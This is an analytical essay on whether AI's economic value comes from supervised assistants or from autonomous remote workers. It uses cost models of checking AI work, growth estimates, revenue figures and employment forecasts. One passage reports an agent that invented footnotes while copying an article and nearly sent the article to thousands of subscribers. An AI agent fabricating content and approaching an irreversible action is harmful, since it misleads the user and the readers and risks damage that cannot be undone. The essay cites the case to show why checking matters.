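OpenAI's researchers would give up a large part of their teams to keep agents that still need supervision, so AI can be very valuable before it can work unsupervised. It is less clear how much of AI's eventual economic value will come from supervised systems. If most of it does, the drop-in remote worker matters less than the definitions based on it suggest. If most of the value instead requires AI that works unchecked, businesses may see modest gains for years and then very large ones.

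### Aschenbrenner's jump

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that describes the drop-in worker, Aschenbrenner argued for a late jump in economic gains. He wrote that a company has to do "tons of schlep" before it can profit from a weaker AI. This is tedious practical work, such as changing its workflows and building software to connect the AI to them. A drop-in worker needs much less of this because the company can put it in a role already set up for an employee.

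He thought companies might take longer to do the tedious work than developers would take to build the drop-in worker. Most firms would then still be getting little from the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the value of AI would rise abruptly. He called this a "sonic boom" effect, but claimed only that it was plausible and that the rise might be "somewhat discontinuous".

The argument fails if companies adapt to weaker models quickly, or if the drop-in worker also takes a lot of tedious work to set up. OpenAI's specialist agents are some evidence for the second possibility, since customers start with pilots in which OpenAI's engineers help define each agent's job.

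### What a checked assistant is worth

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much of the value to come before AI is fully autonomous. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so its transformative effects are likely to appear "long before it is fully humanlike". A company can use AI's strengths straight away if its employees catch the mistakes.

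A simple cost model, with invented figures, illustrates when each side would be right. A person can do a task for w. An AI attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p. Someone can check the result perfectly for v, and a person redoes any failed attempt from scratch. If nobody checks, each error costs the company L. The average costs per task are:

Checked work = a + v + (1 − p)w

Unchecked work = a + (1 − p)L

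Suppose the person costs $400, an AI attempt costs $10 and an unnoticed error costs $2,000. The table compares a job where checking costs $40 with one where it costs $300.

| AI's success rate | Checked work, $40 check | Checked work, $300 check | Unchecked work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250 | $510 | $1,010 |
| 80% | $130 | $390 | $410 |
| 90% | $90 | $350 | $210 |
| 95% | $70 | $330 | $110 |
| 98% | $58 | $318 | $50 |
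| 99% | $54 | $314 | $30 |

With the $40 check, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time cuts the cost from $400 to $130. Dropping the check saves money only if the AI succeeds more than 97.5% of the time, and at that rate checked work costs $60. A flawless AI that nobody checked would still cost $10, so checked work at that rate already achieves 87% of the largest possible saving, and an autonomous worker adds fairly little.

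With the $300 check, the same AI with an 80% success rate saves only $10. Better models hardly help while the employer keeps checking, because even a flawless one would cost $310 including the check. The large saving comes only when the employer stops checking, which brings the cost down to $50 at a 98% success rate. Aschenbrenner's argument fits this kind of job well. Which side is right about a given job therefore depends mostly on how much it costs to check the work.

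More generally, trying an AI and checking its work saves money when p is above (a + v)/w. That threshold is 12.5% with the $40 check and 77.5% with the $300 check. Dropping the check saves money when p is above 1 − v/(L − w). If an unnoticed error cost $20,000 instead of $2,000, the employer should keep the $40 check until the AI succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the $300 check until it succeeded 98.5%.

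Even when checks are expensive, costs in this model fall steadily as reliability improves. Each extra percentage point saves $20 on unchecked work and $4 on checked work. Costs would drop suddenly only if reliability improved very quickly, which it might. Under Ord's constant failure rate, going from 80% to 98% on tasks of the same length takes about 3.5 doublings of the time horizon, or roughly a year at the recent pace, which is faster than most large companies reorganise their work.

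### Why some work is expensive to check

Anson Ho's attempt to automate parts of his own job at Epoch AI shows how much work it can take to check an AI's output. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article summarising a forecasting survey, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions fixed some problems and introduced others. The final draft was readable but had so many small errors that Ho preferred to rewrite it from scratch. The AI's attempt and the checking therefore came on top of the work of writing the article himself.

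Ho also asked an agent to copy a finished article into the newsletter service Substack, the easier part of a publishing job that usually took him about two hours. The agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Checking the footnotes takes little effort compared with apologising to all those readers, so someone would need to check the agent's work even if it rarely failed. Ho ran these trials in early 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

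Developers can make checking cheaper without making the AI more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that code editors such as Cursor let programmers inspect AI-generated code at different levels of detail. In the cost model, if the AI succeeds 80% of the time, cutting the cost of a check from $300 to $40 saves $260 a task. Raising the success rate to 98% while keeping the $300 check saves only $72. A company that builds tools for lawyers or analysts might therefore do better to make the AI's work cheaper to check than to wait for a better model.

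Real checks miss some errors, though, so an employer who relies on cheap ones should find out how many they catch. If a $40 check caught only half of the errors, checked work at an 80% success rate would cost $290 instead of $130. If it caught only 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command, the cost would be about $406, slightly more than having a person do the task.

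A company can also check only the work most likely to be wrong, so the choice is less stark than the two formulas suggest. Suppose an AI succeeds 90% of the time, each check costs $300, and the AI marks a fifth of its work as doubtful. If 80% of its failures are in that fifth, checking only the doubtful work costs an average of $142 a task, compared with $350 for checking everything and $210 for checking nothing. The company gets much of the value of an autonomous worker at a success rate that would worry many employers, provided the AI judges its own uncertainty well.

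### Setup and running costs

The model so far leaves out the costs of reorganising work around a weaker AI, which Aschenbrenner emphasised. Suppose a team does 20 of these tasks a week and must spend $54,000 on new software and procedures before it can use an assistant. At an 80% success rate and with the $40 check, the team saves $270 a task and recovers the money after 200 tasks, or ten weeks. With the $300 check, it saves $10 a task and needs more than five years to recover the money.

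A manager who expected a drop-in worker within two years would be sensible to invest in the first case and wait in the second. If enough managers waited, the jump would be larger when the worker arrived, partly because they had expected its arrival. But the jump would be concentrated in work that is expensive to check, because companies would have little reason to delay elsewhere.

The $10 running cost may also be too low for the first drop-in workers. In a 2025 post that Sharmake reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ege Erdil expected AI's advantages in cost and speed to shrink as it took on harder work. He estimated that computers were about a thousand times faster than people at translation but less than ten times faster at multi-step tasks such as online research. He thought AI that automated all remote work would at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the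 people it replaced.

If an attempt cost $300 instead of $10, unchecked work at 98% reliability would cost $340, and the saving compared with a person would shrink from $350 to $60. Most employers would then have no urgent reason to hire a drop-in worker, even though one existed. Falling prices could bring the large saving later, but its timing would depend more on the price of computation than on when the worker was first built.

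### If AI did all remote work

Matthew Barnett estimated for Epoch AI how much larger the American economy would become if AI did all remote work. He started from the finding that people could do 34% of job tasks remotely. Only about 13% of occupations had all of their five most important tasks classified as remote, so most of the effect would come from automating parts of jobs.

The answer depends on how well additional remote work can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are hard to exchange, and remote work becomes a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper. This happened to American farming, which now accounts for only 1–2% of output. If σ is above 1, the cheaper activity takes up a larger part of the economy, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Barnett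 used a standard formula for total output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of other work, α sets the weight of remote work, and A is general productivity. Barnett assumed that AI would multiply the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and that about half of the people it displaced would move to other work.

For a pessimistic case, Barnett used σ = 0.5, a value economists often use for substitution between food and other goods, because other goods can't replace food for a starving person. The economy then doubles. In his optimistic case, with σ = 10, the economy grows more than tenfold. Over a decade, growth would average more than 7% a year in the pessimistic case and more than 25% in the optimistic one. Barnett thought a tenfold increase was probable.

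He favoured a high elasticity mainly because of evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He also cited a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggested a figure nearer 4.

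The pandemic is weak evidence for σ = 10. It showed that many people could do their existing jobs from home, but not whether a hundred times as much office work could make up for a shortage of nurses or builders. Barnett acknowledged that many in-person jobs might have been suitable for remote work all along, but replied that AI could then automate more of the economy than his 34% suggests. That reply supports a large effect but not a particular elasticity. The estimates for skilled and unskilled workers also come from economies where the ratio of the two changed far less than a hundredfold.

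Even the doubling relies on people changing jobs. In a simple version of the formula with σ = 0.5 and today's shares of work, unlimited remote work raises output by only about 52% if the amount of other work stays the same. If half of the displaced workers move into that other work, the increase is about 90%. If former accountants took years to retrain as electricians, much of the gain would be delayed until they finished.

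Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think such limits might eventually disappear. If computers can do all economically valuable work, the economy automates every task essential to growth, and output rises with computing power. This result assumes AI far more general than a remote worker, since it would also have to do the physical jobs that limit growth in Barnett's pessimistic case.

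### How far checked work can scale

Barnett assumed full automation, so he didn't estimate how much of the gain people could get if they had to check the AI's work. The supply of human checkers limits that gain, and a paper that Clark (2026) discusses in *Import AI 447* calls for building "verification infrastructure" partly for this reason. Barnett's scenarios need at least a hundred times as much remote work, but if checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can get at most ten times as much done, even if the AI never fails.

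How much that limit matters depends on the elasticity. The table uses the same simple version of Barnett's formula and holds the amount of other work constant.

| Increase in remote work | Total output if σ = 0.5 | Total output if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (the most possible with a check on every task) | 1.44 times today's | 3.8 times today's |
| 100 times | 1.51 times today's | 31 times today's |

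If physical work is the main constraint on the economy, AI assistants whose work people check could provide nearly all of the gain, because more office work would be of little use. If remote work can replace most other work, the economy would gain far more from AI that nobody has to check. Autonomy is therefore decisive under the assumptions of people who expect explosive growth, while those who expect other parts of the economy to hold AI back have much less reason to care about it.

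The economist Tyler Cowen belongs to the second group. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, he appeals to the O-ring model, in which one badly done step can ruin a whole product, so very capable workers produce little more when they depend on less capable ones. He thinks this holds back AI wherever it has to work with people. The same reasoning suggests that the gains would jump late in jobs AI could do alone, because automating the last human step would remove what was slowing down the rest.

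Ho expects the human steps in his job to change before they disappear. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If Claude becomes better at that, the hard part will be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Each change makes AI more useful but still leaves a person in the job. Ho thinks this could go "surprisingly far".

### Assisting people or replacing them

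*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030 and distinguishes AI that makes a worker more productive from AI that does a task outright. It finds that, to a first approximation, the productivity gain is the same in both cases, which favors AI assistants whose work people check. The gain depends on labor's share of income, the share of tasks AI affects, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much it cuts the cost each time.

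In their middle scenario, labor's share is 0.6, AI affects 30% of tasks, and people use it in 40% of those cases. Where they use it, productivity rises by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57%. The overall gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a person is still involved in the work.

Total output depends on whether AI does tasks alone, because those tasks draw in investment in computers and other equipment. In this scenario, AI does three-quarters of its tasks alone, and by 2030 output is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. The approximate version of the equations gives a gain of about 9%, or about 5% if AI only ever assists people, so more than half of the gain doesn't require automation.

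The other two scenarios raise output by 1.6% and 32%. These increases are much smaller than Barnett's, mainly because Korinek and colleagues don't assume that AI will do all remote work by 2030. In their most extreme scenario, it does about half of today's office and professional work. They also use an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, so the work AI can't do limits how much the rest can raise output. They present the scenarios as illustrations and give no probabilities for them.

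The comparison assumes that AI saves as much when it assists as when it works alone, which is true only where supervision is cheap. In the cost model, an 80% reliable AI with a $40 check makes work about three times as productive as a person alone, more than the 2.2 times assumed in even the extreme scenario. With a $300 check, the gain is under 3%. Its categories also don't match checked and unchecked work exactly, because a user who hands a whole task to AI may still review the result.

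Automation matters much more for who benefits. In the extreme scenario, where AI does 90% of its tasks alone, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly all of the additional output.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in May 2025 that no level of AI ability would bring sudden economic effects. They contrasted AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which undoubtedly worked and changed the world as soon as it was used. They expected people to disagree about whether a system qualifies as AGI, and they saw no particular reason for other businesses to act when a company announces it.

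Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technology has an economic effect only when people adopt it. Companies have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, while governments and professions settle new rules. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, and they are "extremely skeptical" of drop-in replacements that let a business skip careful testing and integration.

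They also object to OpenAI's definition, under which AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, because they think meeting it depends on the world as much as on the AI. However able an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's job if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Some jobs would also become automatable long before others, so even if each occupation had its own sudden jump, the total across the economy could still rise fairly smoothly.

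Dwarkesh Patel gives the strongest reply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He calls the slow-adoption explanation a "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs require. Companies hire people all the time, and he thinks AI with human-like abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a firm's messages and documents in minutes. An employer also takes a risk with each new recruit, but would know what to expect from another copy of an AI it had already tested.

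Patel borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. Skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy almost immediately, without waiting decades for businesses to reorganise around them, and Byrnes argues that AGI could do whatever they do. If he is right, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly businesses could use AGI, because AGI could learn how a workplace runs by asking colleagues.

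Patel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much of today's AI. He describes a biologist who must identify which dots on her slides are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares slides differently, and Patel thinks training a separate model for every small task in every laboratory would never be worthwhile. A person learns such tasks on the job, without the tedious work that Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to avoid.

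The reply is convincing for an AI that can learn a job as a person does, but weaker for one that meets a definition of AGI and still has odd gaps. An employer can guess a good deal about a recruit from a few years of similar work, but an AI's success at one task is less informative because it may fail at an easier one. Immigrants also arrive in small numbers compared with the workforce, whereas a hundredfold increase in office workers would run into shortages of other things, however quickly each worker settled in.

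Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is also out of date. They wrote that OpenAI's o3 could handle only tasks where errors did little harm, and that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. By late 2026, OpenAI's researchers were giving agents tasks that would take a person most of a day. This suggests that adoption can be quick where agents have the necessary abilities and users know how to check their work. It doesn't refute the claim that adoption is slow, since an AI company is unusually eager to use AI.

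Patel's other evidence is that AI companies earn far less than the tens of trillions of dollars knowledge workers are paid each year, but revenue is a poor measure of what assistants are worth. In the cost model, an employer who pays $10 for an AI attempt and $40 for a check saves $270, so the AI company's revenue is a small fraction of the employer's savings. Patel himself expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without automating all knowledge work.

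In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters broadly agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Both sides can therefore expect fairly gradual economic effects until then, and slow adoption so far is little evidence against a later jump.

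## What employment and business data show so far

No company has publicly shown that an AI can take over its remote jobs in general, so the economic effects of AI so far have come from systems that are not drop-in workers. Sales of AI have grown enormously, while changes in employment are much smaller and harder to attribute to AI, though data on customer support and young office workers provide some early evidence.

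### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes these figures from the company's stock market filing. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, so customers' use of AI grew faster than their spending.

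Much of the money that businesses spend on AI pays for programming. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, among American businesses that use the finance company Ramp, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending in October that Ramp could assign to a department. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts coding at $34.0 billion of a $77.3 billion market for AI applications, or 44%, in its report *2026* (2026). The figures measure different things, because an engineering team may also pay for the AI inside its company's products, and Menlo's application market leaves out companies that buy direct access to a model.

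Neither figure is Anthropic's own share. In a February 2026 announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic put Claude Code's revenue at more than $2.5 billion a year. That is about $625 million a quarter, or 13% of the roughly $4.75 billion that the later growth figures imply for the first quarter. But Claude Code's revenue excludes programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools, and it had more than doubled in six weeks, so the share could have been very different by autumn.

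Some coding revenue comes from work that people don't check. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users make most of the planning decisions, but many let it act without approving each step, and automatic tests do some of the checking. Menlo Ventures thinks spending is highest where agents can act, learn a workflow and verify their results. That fits the cost model, in which AI becomes worthwhile at much lower reliability when checking is cheap.

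Outside programming, most users spend far less than a drop-in worker would be worth. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that users of Claude's business plan who don't write code average under $75 a month, less than 2% of a $50,000 salary. The low price doesn't prove that the AI does little, since competition could make even a very capable worker cheap. But in the same IPO filing, Anthropic describes its "virtual collaborators" as systems that "work alongside humans", which seems to describe what most of these customers are buying.

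In Ramp's data, the top 1% of businesses spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, or about $122,000 a year, while the median business spends $16.32 a month. The heaviest spenders are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These companies spend about a salary's worth on AI for each employee, on top of that person's pay. Some may have bought AI instead of hiring more people, which wouldn't be visible in their current payrolls.

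Menlo Ventures estimates that 55% of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets, and the rest from existing budgets for software or labor. If companies were mainly buying AI to replace employees, more of the money would probably come from payroll. This is weak evidence, though, because a manager who cancels two planned hires and buys AI might well describe the money as a new budget. Menlo also has an interest in arguing that AI expands markets.

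### Customer support

Customer support is a good place to look for AI's effects on jobs because some companies give their support staff an AI assistant that suggests replies, while others let a chatbot deal with customers alone.

The best-known evidence on assistants is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which studied 5,172 support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The AI suggested replies during each conversation, and workers could use, change or ignore them, so it was a checked assistant. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little. The company introduced the assistant before ChatGPT existed, so this economic effect came many years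 before any drop-in worker.

A 15% productivity gain would let a company resolve the same number of issues in 13% fewer working hours (1 − 1/1.15). The company could instead keep all its staff and answer more inquiries.

A fall in call center employment therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that autonomous workers had arrived. With the number of calls unchanged, employment would fall by about 5% if two-fifths of call centers adopted an assistant as good as the one in the study, or if chatbots handled one in twenty average inquiries without help. The total wouldn't show which had happened, or rule out other causes, such as companies moving work abroad. An assistant that helps inexperienced staff most might even encourage such moves, by reducing the advantage of experienced workers in richer countries.

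Some companies that tried to replace support staff with AI changed their minds. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people again. Klarna also kept the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them the next month and apologised. The staff union had argued that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones.

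These two cases are anecdotes, and a company that cuts staff without problems attracts less attention. They also don't show that AI was unable to answer routine questions. Klarna's experience illustrates why a large share of tasks can be a smaller share of a job. Suppose a chatbot takes the easiest two-thirds of chats, and each of the others takes a person twice as long. The chatbot has then removed only half of the work. Commonwealth Bank seems to have misjudged how much work there was, which a company can do however good its AI is.

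Larger effects may still be coming. In October 2026, customer support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks companies may be buying models to run customer service chatbots.

### Young workers

Two groups of economists have reached different conclusions about AI's effect on the labor market as a whole. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of forecasts about American jobs, Stanford University researchers argue that AI has already affected people early in their careers, while the Budget Lab at Yale does not yet see strong signals of an effect.

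The Stanford paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) used payroll records from ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

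The Yale study, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025), uses a government survey of households to measure how much the mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and the shift had begun before ChatGPT's release.

Both findings could easily be true. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 are 8% of the workforce, and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations. A 13% fall in employment among that fifth would remove about 0.2% of all jobs (0.08 × 0.2 × 0.13). That would be hard to see in a measure of the whole workforce, particularly one based on a survey. Payroll records cover enough people to detect a change in such a small group.

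The change may have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Allowing for firm-wide changes removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it if companies cut junior programmers first. One professional forecaster quoted by Metaculus is "quite skeptical" that AI caused most of the job losses people have blamed on it. Both studies also date from 2025, before the much more capable agents of 2026.

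If AI did cause the fall, it didn't need to be autonomous. A senior programmer who used to give routine work to a recruit and review the result can now give it to an AI and review that instead. People check junior employees' work most closely, so an AI whose work is also checked competes most directly with them. This is possible even when the AI does a whole task rather than helping with one, because a person can still inspect the result.

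Forecasters on Metaculus expect unemployment among new graduates to rise. As of 5 December 2026, their median forecasts were 7.9% in 2027, 9.5% in 2030 and 10.5% in 2035. But they expect the overall mix of occupations to change no faster than before, by 8.7% between November 2022 and 2027 and by 12.7% between November 2022 and 2030.

### AGI in 2030, with most jobs still there in 2035

Metaculus forecasters also expect surprisingly little change in total employment, given when other Metaculus users expect AGI. In early December 2026, the hub's headline forecasts were that American employment, compared with 2025, would be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. A separate data page, which Metaculus warns can lag the main site, gave slightly different medians and included forecasts for a future in which AI's benchmark performance stagnates.

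| Year | Headline forecast | Median on the data page | Middle half of the forecast | Median if AI stagnates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +1% | 0% | −2.3% to +1.8% | Not given |
| 2030 | −0.5% | −0.9% | −6.2% to +3.2% | +0.9% |
| 2035 | −4% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | +0.7% |

The last two columns also come from the data page. The difference between the two forecasts for 2035 is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. A fall of 2% or 4% is larger than it looks, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3% over the decade, as Metaculus pointed out when it released its first results. Even so, the fall is modest for a decade in which AGI is expected by April 2030.

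This is partly because the site's AGI question doesn't require the system to be useful as an employee, so one that met the criteria might be too expensive or unreliable for an employer to use. A lab might also reach the milestone with a system it doesn't release.

Slow adoption explains the 2030 employment forecast well, since a system that arrived in April 2030 would have only months to affect that year's figures. According to the hub, 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, and the median forecast for 2030 is 52%. Patrick Molgaard, one of the site's professional forecasters, expects new companies built around AI to displace established ones, which would take several years. He points out that the number of people who process photographs for a living took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made most of the work obsolete.

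Even adoption this slow would have a large effect by 2035. People could do about a third of the tasks in the American economy remotely. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the human labor needed for those tasks halved in five years, about 17% of current work would disappear. But total employment could fall by only 2–4% if most of the people affected found other work.

Some forecasters expect new jobs and higher demand for services that become cheaper. They also expect some jobs to survive because one essential part still needs a person. The forecasts have employment of registered nurses rising by 12% by 2035 and employment of software developers falling by 10%, which is consistent with people moving between occupations. But a 10% fall would be a small effect for AGI to have on software development, where AI is already very capable. The median forecast also has developers' hourly pay rising by almost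 10%, so these forecasters seem to expect AI to leave a lot of valuable work for human programmers.

The forecasts also come from different groups of people. About 1,900 people have contributed to the AGI question, but only 61 to the 2035 employment forecast, including some of the five professionals whom Metaculus asks to explain their reasoning. The smaller group may expect AGI later.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is not enough to reconcile the two forecasts. Someone who accepted both would give an even chance of AGI by April 2030, but only about a one-in-four chance that employment in 2035 would be more than 11% below its 2025 level. Even if every fall that large followed AGI, there would be at least an even chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2030, would not cause one by 2035. That person would therefore have to think that AGI, as Metaculus defines it, could easily leave most jobs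 in place for five years.

The median forecast on the data page puts output per hour 15.4% above its 2025 level in 2030 and 27.5% above it in 2035. That implies growth of about 2.9% a year until 2030, then 2.0% a year, close to the American average since the Second World War. It is strange for growth to slow just after AGI arrives, even if slow adoption might delay a boom. Perhaps no individual forecaster expects this, since somewhat different groups answered for each year and medians don't always combine sensibly. The slowdown is still a good reason not to treat the site's forecasts as a single consistent view of the future.

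Employment figures could also understate the change, because people may work less without losing their jobs. Forecasters expect the average working week to shrink from about 38 hours to 36.5 by 2035. Combined with a 2.2% fall in employment, that would reduce total hours worked by about 6%. Some also expect "dark leisure", in which employees finish their work sooner with AI and spend the rest of the day on something else without telling their employer. Their recorded hours and output would stay the same, so employment and productivity statistics would not show how much time AI had saved.
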